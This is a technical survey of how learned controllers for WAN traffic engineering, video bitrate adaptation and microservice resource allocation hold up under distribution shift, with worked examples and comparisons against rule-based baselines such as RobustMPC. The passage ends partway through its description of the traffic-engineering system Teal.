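# Learned controllers for traffic engineering, video bitrate and microservice resources: how reliable they are when conditions change

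## What learned controllers decide, and what can change around them

Computer networks and cloud services depend on decisions made every few seconds or minutes, such as which paths should carry traffic between two data centers, which video quality a player should download next, and how much processor time each part of an application should get. Engineers have traditionally written the programs that make these decisions by hand. For more than a decade, researchers have also proposed learned controllers, in which a trained machine-learning model either makes the decision itself or supplies a prediction that a fixed rule acts on. Hand-written programs with no trained model are called rule-based controllers, and most comparisons use them as the baseline.

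A learned controller is trained on past or simulated conditions and then runs under new ones. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift, usually called drift when it builds up gradually in a running system. Learned controllers often beat rule-based ones in tests where training and test conditions match, but it is much less settled whether they keep that advantage when conditions change. This matters to operators because an engineer can usually trace a failure in a hand-written program and adjust the rule, while a neural network, as Rotman (2023) points out in *Tackling Deployability Challenges in ML-Powered Networks*, gives the engineer little to trace and nothing obvious to adjust.

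### Traffic engineering

A wide-area network (WAN) connects the distant sites of a cloud company or internet provider, and traffic engineering spreads traffic over its links. *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (Perry, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual model, which consists of sites, links of known capacity, and a fixed set of paths between each pair of sites. The controller receives a series of traffic matrices, which are tables of how much data each site has to send to every other. It then chooses split ratios, the shares of each pair's traffic to send along each path. For example, it might send 60% of the Dublin–Frankfurt traffic on the direct path and 40% through Amsterdam. At some large providers, the controller sets new ratios every few minutes. It must do this before the next interval's traffic arrives, so it uses the matrices from earlier intervals.

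The most common score in this research is maximum link utilization (MLU). A link's utilization is the traffic that the ratios place on it divided by its capacity, and the MLU is the highest utilization of any link. At an MLU of 0.8, all demands could grow by a quarter before the busiest link filled up. Operators prefer a low MLU because it leaves room for failures and surges and delays the purchase of new capacity. Another common score is total flow, the amount of traffic the network delivers without overloading any link.

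Neither score quite matches what operators want. Bothra, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *GATE*, a study from Google and two universities, report that many operators aim for max-min fairness, which makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The study sets learned solvers aside because they do not support that goal. Sharma, Mishra and colleagues, in *Beyond MLU*, simulated file downloads over three providers' networks, using traffic recorded in 2004 and 2005, and found that one routing scheme could have twice the MLU of another and serve applications just as well. Links lose almost no packets until they are nearly full, so a controller whose MLU rises from 0.4 to 0.5 has probably not hurt anyone yet, but a rise from 0.9 to 1.1 means dropped traffic.

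Traffic engineering also has to be fast. Most deployed systems gather demands periodically and optimize centrally, and Ghavidel, Namyar and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-optimal Online Traffic Engineering* that these systems can take minutes to react to a failure or a change in demand. Bothra and colleagues found that an exact solver took about 350 seconds on one large cloud WAN, during which the traffic matrix changed by about 20%. Neural networks are appealing here largely because they produce split ratios quickly.

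### Video bitrate

Streaming services cut each video into chunks, typically two to six seconds long, and store every chunk at several qualities. The player downloads chunks into a buffer while it plays them. Adaptive bitrate (ABR) control chooses which quality of each chunk to fetch. A highly compressed chunk looks worse, but a large one may arrive after the buffer has emptied, freezing the picture (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019, *Learning in situ*).

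Suppose a video player has 8 seconds of video in its buffer and requests a 4-second chunk of 20 megabits. At 4 megabits per second, the download takes 5 seconds, so the buffer falls to 3 seconds and then rises to 7 when the chunk arrives. At 2 megabits per second, the download takes 10 seconds. The buffer empties after 8 seconds, playback freezes for 2 seconds, and it resumes with only 4 seconds of video in the buffer.

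The controller's main inputs are the buffer level and the speed of recent downloads. It chooses from a short list of bitrates. Pensieve, a neural-network controller that many later studies test, has six, ranging from 300 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second. Studies measure a controller's success with a quality of experience (QoE) score. *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) uses the standard linear form, which takes each chunk's bitrate, subtracts penalties for stalls and bitrate changes, and averages the result over all chunks. Yan and colleagues instead use SSIM, a measure of how closely a compressed frame resembles the original, and found that controllers that maximize bitrate directly deliver less picture quality per byte. Because studies define QoE differently, their scores are rarely comparable.

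### Resources for microservices

Many cloud applications consist of dozens of small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. One click may trigger a login check, two database lookups and a recommendation model. In *Autothrottle*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) define the control problem as meeting a service-level objective (SLO) with as little processor (CPU) capacity as possible. The SLO is usually a limit on the latency of the slowest 1% of requests. The controller uses request rates, CPU use and latency to decide how many copies of each service to run, or how much CPU each may use.

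Success here means keeping both cost and SLO violations low. A controller can reduce either one by letting the other rise, so a study that reports only CPU savings or only violations doesn't show whether the controller succeeded.

The time scales range widely. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running such services on clusters, the rule-based autoscaler runs every 15 seconds by default to adjust the number of copies of a service. *SLO-Scaler* (2026) gives a delay of 30 to 90 seconds before such threshold rules take effect, long enough for a burst to break the SLO. In Autothrottle, simple local rules adjust each service's CPU quota about once a second, and a learned component sets the targets for those rules about once a minute.

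### Models that decide and models that predict

Pensieve's neural network takes the player's state as input and chooses the bitrate directly. In Fugu, by Yan and colleagues, the neural network only predicts a probability distribution for how long a chunk of a given size would take to arrive. A classical planning rule then picks the chunks that maximize expected QoE over the next few steps.

The forecast with the lowest expected error can still lead to a bad decision. Perry and colleagues show this with a small network, whose link capacities are scaled here to 100 units. Sites A and B both send traffic to site D. Each has a direct link to D and can also send traffic through site C, but the two share a single link from C to D. In every interval, one of the two sites, chosen at random, has 167 units to send and the other has 83. The best single forecast, judged by average squared error, is 125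 for each. The ideal plan for that forecast puts two thirds of each site's traffic on its direct link. The site with 167 units then sends 111 over a link that can carry only 100. Sending 60% of each site's traffic over its direct link and 40% through C would keep every link within capacity in both cases. A model trained to choose the split directly can find this solution, which is the idea behind their system, DOTE.

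The two designs also tend to be trained differently. In supervised learning, the model learns from recorded examples with known answers, such as how many seconds a chunk of a given size took to download. Decisions usually have no known answers to learn from. Nobody can look up the correct bitrate for a half-full buffer and a fading signal, because it depends on what happens afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries actions, receives a score, and shifts toward actions that score well over time. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, stress that this leaves testers without a reference answer for any given state. Reinforcement learning also needs an environment that responds to each action, which in practice usually means a simulator, and anything the simulator gets wrong is a distribution shift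 from the first day of use.

Perry and colleagues train DOTE's network directly on past traffic matrices, without trial and error, because they can compute the maximum link utilization that any traffic split would have produced on a recorded matrix.

### What can change

Perry and colleagues prove that their training method reaches the lowest possible average MLU, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The proof assumes that any sequence of recent traffic matrices is as likely in use as in training. They correctly call assumptions of this kind "fundamental to any data-driven approach" to the problem. This assumption can fail in several ways.

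A learned controller's inputs may shift. On Microsoft's WAN, Perry and colleagues saw traffic to and from customers exceed 100 times its average for long periods. *Teal* (2022), which presents another learned traffic-engineering system, treats huge unforeseen surges as a lesser concern in cloud WANs, because software "brokers" ration bandwidth among applications and the control loop corrects itself every few minutes. The two accounts mostly concern different traffic. A broker can hold back a bulk copy between a company's own data centers, but it can't control traffic from the public's phones and browsers. How much surprise a learned controller will face therefore depends heavily on whose traffic the network carries.

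The system may also change while demand stays the same. Network links fail or lose part of their capacity, and Bothra and colleagues counted hundreds of capacity changes a day in one cloud WAN. In microservices, developers usually cause the change by continually releasing new versions, often with several versions of one service running side by side. Wang and colleagues conclude that keeping an accurate map of the dependencies between services can be impractical. A model may therefore be allocating CPU based on how an earlier version of the application behaved.

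The population of users can also change. A video service that opens in a new country runs the same program on the same players, but its new users' connections behave differently. Rotman reports that Pensieve, trained on recordings from Belgium, scored worse on Norwegian ones than a program that picked bitrates at random.

The last kind of change comes from the controller itself, because its actions alter the data it receives next. The download speed a video player measures, for example, depends partly on the size of the chunk it requested. Transport protocols take time to discover how much bandwidth is free, so a small chunk can finish downloading before the connection reaches full speed, and the player then underestimates the bandwidth. In *Confused, Timid, and Unstable*, Huang, Handigol and colleagues (2012) measured Hulu, Netflix and Vudu and found that poor bandwidth estimates could set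 off a feedback loop, which they named the "downward spiral", that made video quality variable and needlessly poor.

This matters for testing as well as for control. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian et al., 2022) examined over 230,000 sessions from Puffer, a public streaming site that assigns viewers to bitrate algorithms at random. Random assignment should give every algorithm the same mix of connections, yet the recorded speeds differed between two of the algorithms. The recordings therefore depend partly on the algorithm that was running, and replaying them to test a new one can reverse the result. For a retuned version of one algorithm, a standard replay simulator predicted 1.34 times as much stalling as a simple buffer-based rule. When Alomar and colleagues tested it with real viewers, it stalled 0.7 times as much as that rule.

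Traffic engineering has its own feedback loop, in which routing changes the traffic being routed. *Cooperative Content Distribution and Traffic Engineering in an ISP Network* (Jiang, Zhang-Shen and colleagues, 2009) observes that the standard formulation treats the traffic matrix as constant, even though content companies pick the servers with the lowest delay and routing changes the delays. Sharma and colleagues give a small example. Two links join site 1 to site 2, and a third joins it to site 3, each with a capacity of 100. People at site 1 want 100 units of content that both other sites hold, and 20 units that only site 2 holds. At first the three links carry 0, 70 and 50. The controller starts using the idle first link as well, expecting loads of 35, 35 and 50. But that link is fast, so some downloads move to it from site 3, and the loads settle at 60, 35 and 25. The maximum link utilization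 (MLU) falls from 0.7 to 0.6, rather than to the expected 0.5.

A microservice's measured CPU use cannot exceed its quota, so once a service reaches that quota, a controller that learns from usage will underestimate demand. The symptoms may also appear in other services. Wang and colleagues describe services that look slow only because they are waiting for a CPU-starved service further down the chain, and one whose CPU use rose while it waited. End-to-end latency would reveal the mistake, but it rises late because requests build up in queues first.

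### Why an average can mislead, and what regret adds

The usual way to test a trained model is to run it on data held back from training and report its average performance. This can reveal whether the model has merely memorized its training examples, but it is nearly useless for detecting problems under distribution shift, because the held-back data come from the same source as the training data.

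He and Liu trained three learned bitrate controllers on one group of datasets, mostly of slow connections. On held-out traces from the same group, all three beat RobustMPC, a rule-based controller that plans several chunks ahead, by 0.210 to 0.222 QoE points. He and Liu then tested on four datasets from outside that group, covering 4G, 5G, Wi-Fi and Norwegian 3G. A rule-based controller came first on three of the four. On the 5G data, the best learned controller trailed the best rule-based one by 2.4 points, a far larger gap than any in the first test.

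Even a representative sample can conceal trouble if the trouble is rare. Take an invented video service with three kinds of session:

| Kind of session | Share of sessions | Learned controller's QoE | Rule-based controller's QoE | Best achievable QoE | Learned controller's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary connection | 96% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Train in a long tunnel | 2% | −4.0 | −4.1 | −3.9 | 0.1 |
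| Fast but jumpy connection | 2% | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The learned controller has the higher average score, 1.85 to 1.69. Its failure is in the last row, where the score is unremarkable but the viewer could have had something much better. Sorting sessions from lowest score to highest would instead lead an engineer to the tunnel, where there is nothing to fix because no program can download video without a signal.

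Regret is the quantity that picks out the last row: the score that was achievable under given conditions minus the score the controller got. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, write it for a controller π and a sequence of conditions e as

R(e) = J(π*ₑ; e) − J(π; e),

where J is the expected total score and π*ₑ is the best controller for exactly those conditions, out of some reference class. When conditions are hopeless, both terms are low and the regret stays small.

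Real data show the same reversal as the invented table. In He and Liu's tests, the learned controller Merina scored lower on Norwegian 3G (−0.22) than on 5G (1.58), but it fell further short of the best possible score on 5G. The best possible choices, computed with each session's whole future known, would have scored 0.15 on Norwegian 3G and 4.21 on 5G, so Merina's regret was about 0.4 on 3G and 2.6 on 5G.

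These numbers depend on the choice of reference. No working controller can match an all-knowing reference, or oracle, so regret measured against one includes losses from events nobody could have foreseen. Measured against the best of the five controllers He and Liu had available, Merina's regret falls to about 0.1 in Norway but is still 2.4 on 5G. Hè and colleagues also use a collection of existing rule-based controllers as their reference. A better controller than any of these may exist, so regret measured this way can understate the true loss. Regret also doesn't measure how often losses occur, and a regret of 2.0 in one session out of fifty is a different business problem from the same regret in half of them.

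### The kinds of evidence

Simulation is the easiest way to test a bitrate controller on unfamiliar networks, and it lets researchers run two controllers under identical conditions thousands of times. Tests of learned traffic engineering mostly replay recorded traffic matrices, with demand altered or links removed, and assume that the traffic would not have reacted to the routing. Microservice tests can be more realistic because researchers can run open-source applications on a real cluster, with real queues and delays, though the applications are small and the researchers choose the load.

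Live trials test algorithms under real conditions instead of simulated ones. Puffer randomly assigns an algorithm to each viewer, so differences between the groups come from the algorithms or from chance, and statistical analysis can estimate how much is due to chance. Companies have run their own trials on far more traffic, but they decide which results to publish.

Unlike these methods, worst-case search deliberately looks for bad cases, using a program to find the inputs on which a controller loses the most performance. This is fairly straightforward for an allocator that makes one decision per traffic matrix. It is much harder for a controller that acts step by step, because each action changes what comes next. Formal verification tries to prove that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given range. A final line of work assumes that failures will happen and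 studies hard limits on what the learned controller may do, along with fallbacks, which are simpler trusted controllers that take over when the learned one looks unreliable.

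## Simulation tests of video bitrate controllers on unfamiliar networks

### How the simulator works

Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, described a simulator whose design many later studies have kept. It does not model individual packets. It needs only the file size of every chunk at every quality, and a bandwidth trace, a recording of how fast some real connection was from moment to moment. For each chunk it works through these steps:

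1. The controller picks a bitrate, and the simulator looks up the chunk's size at that bitrate.
2. Starting from the current point in the trace, the simulator adds up the data that the recorded bandwidth would have delivered until the chunk is complete. The time this takes is the download time.
3. It drains the buffer by the download time. If the download outlasts the buffer, the difference is a stall.
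4. It adds the chunk's playing time, usually 4 seconds, to the buffer. If the buffer is then over its limit (60 seconds in most studies), the player waits before the next request.
5. It passes the new measurements to the controller and carries on from the point in the trace where it left off, starting the trace again if it runs out.

In ReForge, He and Liu make the simulation somewhat more realistic by counting only 95% of the bandwidth as video data, adding an 80-millisecond round trip to each download, and randomly varying each download time by up to 10% either way.

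These simulators are very fast because they don't model individual packets. The 2017 simulator played 100 hours of video in 10 minutes. ReForge's simulator, which runs thousands of sessions at once on a graphics processor, plays 8,192 sessions of about three minutes each in half a second.

With its usual weights, the linear QoE score for chunk i is

rᵢ = bᵢ − 4.3 Rᵢ − |bᵢ − bᵢ₋₁|

where bᵢ is the chunk's bitrate in megabits per second and Rᵢ is the stall in seconds. The weight of 4.3 matches the highest bitrate on offer, so one second of stalling cancels everything a top-quality chunk earns.

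Suppose a player has 5 seconds of video in its buffer, its last chunk was at 1.85 megabits per second, and the bandwidth drops from 3.8 to 1.2 after the next download. Leaving out overhead and noise, a controller that reacts one chunk too late gets these scores:

| Chunk | Bandwidth (Mbps) | Bitrate chosen (Mbps) | Download time | Stall | Buffer afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 2.85 | 3 s | 0 s | 6 s | 2.85 − 0 − 1.00 = 1.85 |
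| 2 | 1.2 | 2.85 | 9.5 s | 3.5 s | 4 s | 2.85 − 15.05 − 0 = −12.20 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 2.5 s | 0 s | 5.5 s | 0.75 − 0 − 2.10 = −1.35 |

The average score is −3.9. Dropping to a bitrate of 0.75 at the second chunk would have given scores of 1.85, −1.35 and 0.75, an average of 0.42. Bitrate controllers differ mostly in how they handle moments like this one and in how much quality they give up the rest of the time to be safe.

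### How three controllers choose

Buffer-based control chooses the bitrate using only the amount of video in the buffer. A typical version requests the lowest bitrate when the buffer is nearly empty, the highest when it is nearly full, and steps up in between. It doesn't estimate bandwidth, so it avoids errors in estimating it, but it has to wait for the buffer to fill before it can use a fast connection.

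RobustMPC estimates bandwidth by taking the harmonic mean of recent download speeds and dividing it by one plus the worst error among its last five predictions. If the mean is 4 megabits per second and the worst prediction was off by 60%, it plans for 4 / 1.6 = 2.5 megabits per second. It then tries every combination of bitrates for the next five chunks (7,776 of them with six bitrates) and predicts the QoE of each using the buffer arithmetic above. It requests the next chunk at the first bitrate in the best combination, and plans again after the download. RobustMPC can be too cautious. Mao and colleagues show a jumpy synthetic network averaging about 4.5 megabits per second on which its estimates hovered around 2 megabits per second, so it kept quality low while its buffer kept growing.

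Pensieve chooses bitrates with a neural network, without explicit planning. According to Zangooei and colleagues, the network takes 25 numbers: the last bitrate, the speeds and download times of the past eight chunks, the buffer level, the number of chunks left, and six values for the options on the next chunk. It outputs six scores, one per bitrate. Through reinforcement learning in the simulator, with total QoE as the reward, it can learn how much buffer a particular kind of network needs.

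Mao and colleagues reported that Pensieve achieved average QoE gains of 12% to 25% over the best existing controller. They also reported that a version trained only on synthetic traces beat the existing controllers on real broadband and 3G recordings. Later studies have tested this claim about generalization much harder.

### Trained on slow connections, tested on fast ones

The ReForge comparison is one of the most thorough of these tests. It includes three learned controllers, Pensieve, Merina and PaMoE. Merina adds a network that compresses recent bandwidth into a short code, which the policy uses as an extra input, and PaMoE combines several specialist networks. Each controller learned from about 315 million simulated downloads, and He and Liu trained each one five times from different random starting points.

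The training traces, which He and Liu call 3G, averaged 2.7 megabits per second. Some are actually recordings of American home broadband, and others come from Puffer, the public streaming site. On held-out traces from the same sources, all three controllers beat RobustMPC, with average scores over the five runs of 1.635, 1.641 and 1.635. These scores differed less than those from separate training runs of the same controller, so the extra components in Merina and PaMoE gave no benefit on these traces.

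He and Liu then ran the best version of each on other datasets, with 8,192 sessions per dataset. They needed that many because the QoE of a single session has a standard deviation of 1.70, about as large as the average QoE. With 512 sessions, the average still varied by about 0.065 between random draws.

| Test data | Mean bandwidth (Mbps) | Video | Pensieve | Merina | PaMoE | RobustMPC | Best of five controllers |
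|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five "3G" sets, as in training | 2.7 | as in training | 1.58 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.37 | 1.59 (Pensieve or Merina) |
| HSR | 7.6 | as in training | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.03 | 2.91 | 3.04 (Pensieve) |
| Norway 3G | 2.1 | larger chunks | −0.47 | −0.22 | −0.13 | −0.59 | −0.13 (PaMoE) |
| Solis Wi-Fi | 24.2 | larger chunks | 1.77 | 1.62 | 1.14 | 2.16 | 2.16 (RobustMPC) |
| Ghent | 31.5 | larger chunks | 2.76 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 3.02 | 3.02 (RobustMPC) |
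| Lumos 4G | 40.6 | larger chunks | 2.29 | 2.24 | 1.70 | 2.77 | 2.77 (RobustMPC) |
| Lab | 59.8 | larger chunks | 3.37 | 3.19 | 2.50 | 3.66 | 3.66 (RobustMPC) |
| Lumos 5G | 476.8 | larger chunks | 1.18 | 1.58 | 1.05 | 3.81 | 4.03 (FDASH) |

Three controllers that performed interchangeably on the matching test ended up as much as 0.9 apart, and RobustMPC beat all three on every fast network. He and Liu attribute this to RobustMPC's method, which plans with the real chunk sizes and a measured speed and does not depend on past training. At 477 megabits per second, RobustMPC simply divides by a larger number, whereas a neural network trained on inputs a hundred times smaller can produce almost any output.

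In this table, the six datasets with larger chunks differ in both the network and the video. He and Liu used a different video for them, with chunks 3.3 to 9.2 times larger at each quality level. On HSR, they changed only the network, and the learned controllers kept their lead. This suggests that the video caused the worse results on the six datasets, but does not prove it.

A smaller experiment in the same study suggests otherwise, at least for 5G. He and Liu connected four controllers to hls.js, a browser player, and limited its download speed to follow the traces. This time the chunk sizes matched the training video's to within 1.4%. On three Lumos 5G traces, Pensieve averaged 1.04 and RobustMPC 4.06. On 4G, they averaged 2.18 and 4.13. So unfamiliar speeds were enough to make Pensieve choose badly, even though the right choice on such a connection is nearly always the top quality. By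 contrast, HSR's average speed is close to that of one of the training sets. New recordings seem to be much less of a problem when their speeds fall within the training range.

Hand-written controllers can also perform badly when the network changes. FDASH, a rule-based controller that scales its speed estimate up or down according to the buffer, was the best of the five controllers on 5G but scored −13.5 on Wi-Fi. He and Liu's main comparison covers nine datasets. RobustMPC's largest gap from the best score on any dataset was about 0.5, compared with 2.4 to 3.0 for the learned controllers and 15.6 for FDASH.

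### Training on more conditions

The 3G-trained controllers were not trained on 4G, 5G or Wi-Fi, so their scores there measure the effect of distribution shift and are little evidence of how well a learned controller could do if trained on those networks. In *SABR*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Pensieve and other learned controllers on Lumos 4G, Lumos 5G and Solis Wi-Fi traces and tested them on held-out traces from the same sets. Their scores are totals over a 49-chunk video with bitrates of up to 40 megabits per second, so they aren't comparable with ReForge's. With this training, Pensieve beat RobustMPC on 5G (1,828 to 1,697) but still lost on 4G (1,161 to 1,283) and Wi-Fi (448 to 590).

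Luo and colleagues' controller, SABR, first imitates a search procedure that looks five chunks ahead, then learns by trial and error. It beat Pensieve on all three sets and narrowly beat RobustMPC on 4G, but lost to RobustMPC on Wi-Fi. On the Ghent traces, which were not used to train SABR or Pensieve, RobustMPC scored 1,075, SABR 1,024 and Pensieve 652.

The two studies also disagree about slow networks. ReForge's learned controllers won on all five families of traces, but Luo and colleagues found RobustMPC ahead of Pensieve on four of the same five. Luo and colleagues averaged ten trained models, while He and Liu kept the best of five for ReForge. Luo's version of RobustMPC also plans five chunks ahead, while ReForge's plans three. Either difference would favor the learned controllers in ReForge, though neither study tests by how much. A lead of 0.2 over "RobustMPC" should therefore be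 read as a lead over one version of it.

Simply adding more kinds of network to the training set can make learned controllers less competitive. In *GENET*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained bitrate controllers on narrow, medium and wide ranges of simulated conditions. As the range grew, the controllers' advantage over rule-based planning shrank quickly, even on test conditions from the same range, and in a substantial share of those conditions they did worse than the rule-based planner. This is likely because each training update uses only a few dozen simulated networks. When the range is wide, one batch may be mostly slow links and the next mostly fast ones, so the updates push the policy in different directions.

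Xia and colleagues' system, Genet, trains on a curriculum, a schedule that chooses which conditions to practice next. After every ten rounds of ordinary training it searches for the settings p (bandwidth range, how often the bandwidth changes, buffer size and so on) that maximize

Gap(p) = R(rule-based, p) − R(learned, p)

where R is the average score over ten simulated networks with those settings. It then draws 30% of the next training networks from there. The gap is a regret with an ordinary rule-based controller as its reference.

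A policy's gap to an all-knowing oracle was a worse guide to which traces to train on than its gap to a simple rule. In one example, the policy was further from the optimum on traces with small, frequent fluctuations than on traces with large, rare ones. Training on the traces with frequent fluctuations barely helped there and worsened performance on the others, while training on the traces with rare fluctuations improved both. Part of any gap to an oracle comes from events nobody could foresee, whereas falling short of a simple rule proves that better performance was possible.

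On fresh conditions from the training range, Genet's bitrate controllers scored 8% to 25% higher than ones trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also did better on real broadband and Norwegian traces when all training was synthetic. Xia and colleagues caution that Genet doesn't optimize for conditions outside its training range, such as when a congestion controller, a program that sets how fast to send data, is trained on links of up to 100 megabits per second and then used on a gigabit link. Luo and colleagues say a curriculum may make a policy forget earlier conditions, but they did not run Genet. Xia and colleagues had tested for this and found only a mild effect.

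Meta-learning trains a controller, such as Merina, to adapt to whatever network it is on instead of covering every network in advance. In ReForge's tests, Merina beat Pensieve on the 5G and Norwegian data but did worse on Wi-Fi, Ghent, Lumos 4G and Lab. It never beat RobustMPC on a fast network. The controller still learns how to adapt from its training traces, and 3G traces contain no examples of adapting to 5G. *NSMA* (He and Liu, 2026) still uses this kind of test, with test bandwidths that differ from training by up to two orders of magnitude.

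### Choosing among fixed controllers

He and Liu's remedy, ReForge, leaves five controllers (Pensieve, Merina, PaMoE, RobustMPC and FDASH) unchanged and adjusts only a few IF-THEN rules that decide which of them picks the next bitrate. Claude Opus 4.7, a large language model (LLM), writes the rules in advance, and an ordinary program applies them, so no LLM runs during playback.

The first rules came from measurements on the 3G traces alone. They used Pensieve at low speeds and Merina at high ones, with a gradual transition between 5.5 and 7.5 megabits per second. This was reasonable given the measurements, but the rules performed worse than RobustMPC alone, averaging 1.43 against 1.66 across nine datasets (the five 3G sets, Lumos 4G, Lumos 5G, Solis Wi-Fi and Norway 3G).

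The four other networks then arrived one at a time. For each, ReForge records 16 sessions and replays every controller on them. The LLM receives the results, with the networks' names removed so that it can't rely on what it may know about the datasets, and writes a complete new set of rules. ReForge deploys the new rules only if they pass two conditions in replay. Write Q(π, u) for the average QoE of rules π on network u, and let π′ be the new rules:

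- The average of Q(π′, u) − Q(π, u) over all networks served so far must be at least 0.01.
- For every network served so far, Q(π′, u) must be no more than 0.01 below the best score that any deployed rules have reached on it.

The second condition compares each revision's score with the best score so far. If each revision only had to stay within 0.01 of the last one, ten revisions could lose 0.1 on the same network without any failing.

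The threshold of 0.01 is smaller than the simulator's noise, since an average over 8,192 sessions varies by about 0.026 between random draws. The threshold is still usable because both sets of rules play the same sessions with the same random delays, so most of the noise cancels when ReForge subtracts one score from the other.

| Method of choosing | Average on five 3G sets | Average on all nine datasets |
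|---|---|---|
| RobustMPC always | 1.37 | 1.66 |
| LLM's first rules, never revised | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| LLM's rules, revised under the test | 1.58 | 1.79 |
| Random changes to the rules, under the test | 1.58 | 1.77 |
| Small neural network, retrained, under the test | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Small neural network, retrained, no test | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| Best of the five controllers on each dataset | 1.59 | 1.86 |
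| Oracle that knows each session's future | 1.82 | 2.12 |

The rise from 1.43 to 1.79 came from revising the rules, not from the acceptance test. ReForge directly compares results with and without the test only for a small neural network used in place of the rules. As new networks arrived, He and Liu retrained the neural network 24 times. Every version performed better on the newest network but worse on at least one earlier one, so the test rejected all 24 and the neural network stayed unchanged. Without the test, its 3G average fell from 1.55 to 1.44. The LLM's rules were easier to change without side effects, but the test still rejected four versions for performing worse on an earlier network.

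Most of the improvement came at the first step. After 16 sessions on Lumos 4G, the LLM changed the rules to use RobustMPC instead of Merina at high speeds. Merina is a neural network trained on 3G and had not been trained on those speeds. The change raised the nine-dataset average to 1.76 and the 5G score from 1.43 to 3.76, before any 5G session had been recorded. Random changes to the rules did nearly as well overall, with an average of 1.77, although each round took 32 times as long. The LLM's advantage appeared late, when the remaining gains were small and scattered.

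The conditions also make ReForge slow to adopt a revision that helps only one network. The first condition averages over all networks served so far, so by the fourth arrival such a revision must raise the score on that network by 0.09. In one run the LLM repeatedly proposed using FDASH at very high speeds, which would have raised the 5G score by about 0.05. The proposal failed the test until the LLM combined it with improvements on two other networks.

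In the browser player, ReForge's final rules averaged 2.52 over 27 traces, compared with 2.31 for RobustMPC. The difference of 0.21 has a standard error of 0.10, and ReForge did better on 15 of the traces, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

### What replay can and cannot settle

In a replay, every controller gets the same network conditions at each moment, which is impossible to arrange with real viewers. Researchers can therefore measure small differences between controllers and compute what an oracle would have scored.

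A replay test can only check the conditions in its traces. When He and Liu changed the order in which the networks arrived, a revision for Lumos 5G passed the replay test but lowered the score on Norway 3G, whose recordings had not yet arrived. An operator running the same procedure would have had no warning of this loss, which lasted until those recordings came in and a later revision repaired it.

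The trace also fixes the bandwidth at each second of the simulation, whatever the player requests. Mao and colleagues say their simulator matches real players provided that the transport protocol gets close to the connection's full capacity. On real connections it often doesn't, particularly for small chunks, and Alomar and colleagues found the resulting bias in replays of Puffer's data. On a live service, as He and Liu acknowledge, they would have to estimate the capacity from download logs, which would make the replay approximate. Their browser test doesn't avoid this problem, because it ran on one machine with no added latency or packet loss.

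The traces also don't show how common each condition is. In ReForge's results, Pensieve beats RobustMPC by 0.22 on the 3G sets and loses by 2.63 on Lumos 5G. In a service with only these two kinds of session, Pensieve would be the better choice only if fewer than about 8% of sessions were like the 5G ones.

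## Replay tests of learned traffic engineering under shifting demand and failures

Replay is simpler for traffic engineering than for video, because no buffer level carries over from one interval to the next. Researchers can also compute the best possible split for each recorded traffic matrix exactly, so most studies report the controller's maximum link utilization (MLU) divided by the MLU of that split. A ratio of 1.05, or a gap of 5%, means the busiest link was 5% fuller than necessary.

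### From forecasts to direct training

The classical method has two steps. A program forecasts the next traffic matrix from recent ones, and a solver then finds the split ratios that minimize the MLU for that forecast. Write Dₛₜ for the forecast traffic from site s to site t, rₚ for the share of it that takes path p, and cₑ for the capacity of link e. The solver looks for the smallest m that satisfies two conditions:

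- On every link e, Σ Dₛₜ rₚ ≤ m cₑ, where the sum covers all paths p that use the link.
- For every pair of sites, the shares rₚ are not negative and add up to 1.

This is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard solvers can solve exactly.

Suppose links X and Y each have a capacity of 10. Pair 1 may use both links, and pair 2 only Y. For forecast demands of 12 and 4, the best plan sends two thirds of pair 1's traffic over X. Each link then carries 8, and the MLU is 0.8, the lowest possible with 16 units of traffic on 20 units of capacity. Now suppose pair 2 sends 7 instead of 4. X still carries 8, but Y carries 4 + 7 = 11, so the MLU is 1.1 and Y drops traffic. Sending 9.5 of pair 1's 12 units over X would have put 9.5 on each link, for an MLU of 0.95. The plan's MLU is about 16% higher than this oracle value.

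DOTE, from Perry and colleagues, replaces both steps with one neural network. Its training repeats three operations:

1. Feed the network 12 consecutive recorded matrices and read off its split ratios.
2. Compute the MLU that those ratios would have caused on the thirteenth matrix.
3. Change the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers this MLU.

The third operation works because the MLU is a maximum of simple sums, so its derivative gives the direction in which to change the traffic split. With demands of 12 and 7, Y is the busiest link, and each extra percentage point of pair 1's traffic on X lowers the MLU by 0.012, so training moves more of that traffic to X.

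But training lowers the average MLU, which can allow occasional overloads. Suppose pair 2 sends 4 in nine intervals out of ten and 7 in the tenth, with no warning in the earlier traffic. Keeping the two-thirds split gives an average MLU of 0.83, while the split that suits the surge gives 0.95 in every interval, so a perfectly trained DOTE would keep the two-thirds split and overload Y during each surge.

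Perry and colleagues trained DOTE on the first 75% of each recording and tested it on the rest. The recordings came from Microsoft's WAN and two research networks, Abilene in the United States (11 sites) and GÉANT in Europe (23 sites). The classical method also did well on Abilene and on traffic between Microsoft's own data centers, where demand is easy to forecast. It did much worse than DOTE on GÉANT and on Microsoft's full WAN, which also carries customer traffic. Across all the tests, DOTE outperformed the alternatives by up to 25% at the median and 170% at the 99th percentile.

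### What the later systems change

Teal speeds up the solver's job and does not address forecasting. It takes the current demands from bandwidth brokers, along with the link capacities. A graph neural network first passes information between connected links and paths, so a crowded link affects the representation of every path that uses it. A second network then sets the split ratios for one pair of sites at a time. Reinforcement learning trains these separate decisions toward a shared goal, usually maximizing total flow. Finally, two to five rounds of a classical optimization algorithm move traffic off links that the neural networks have overloaded.

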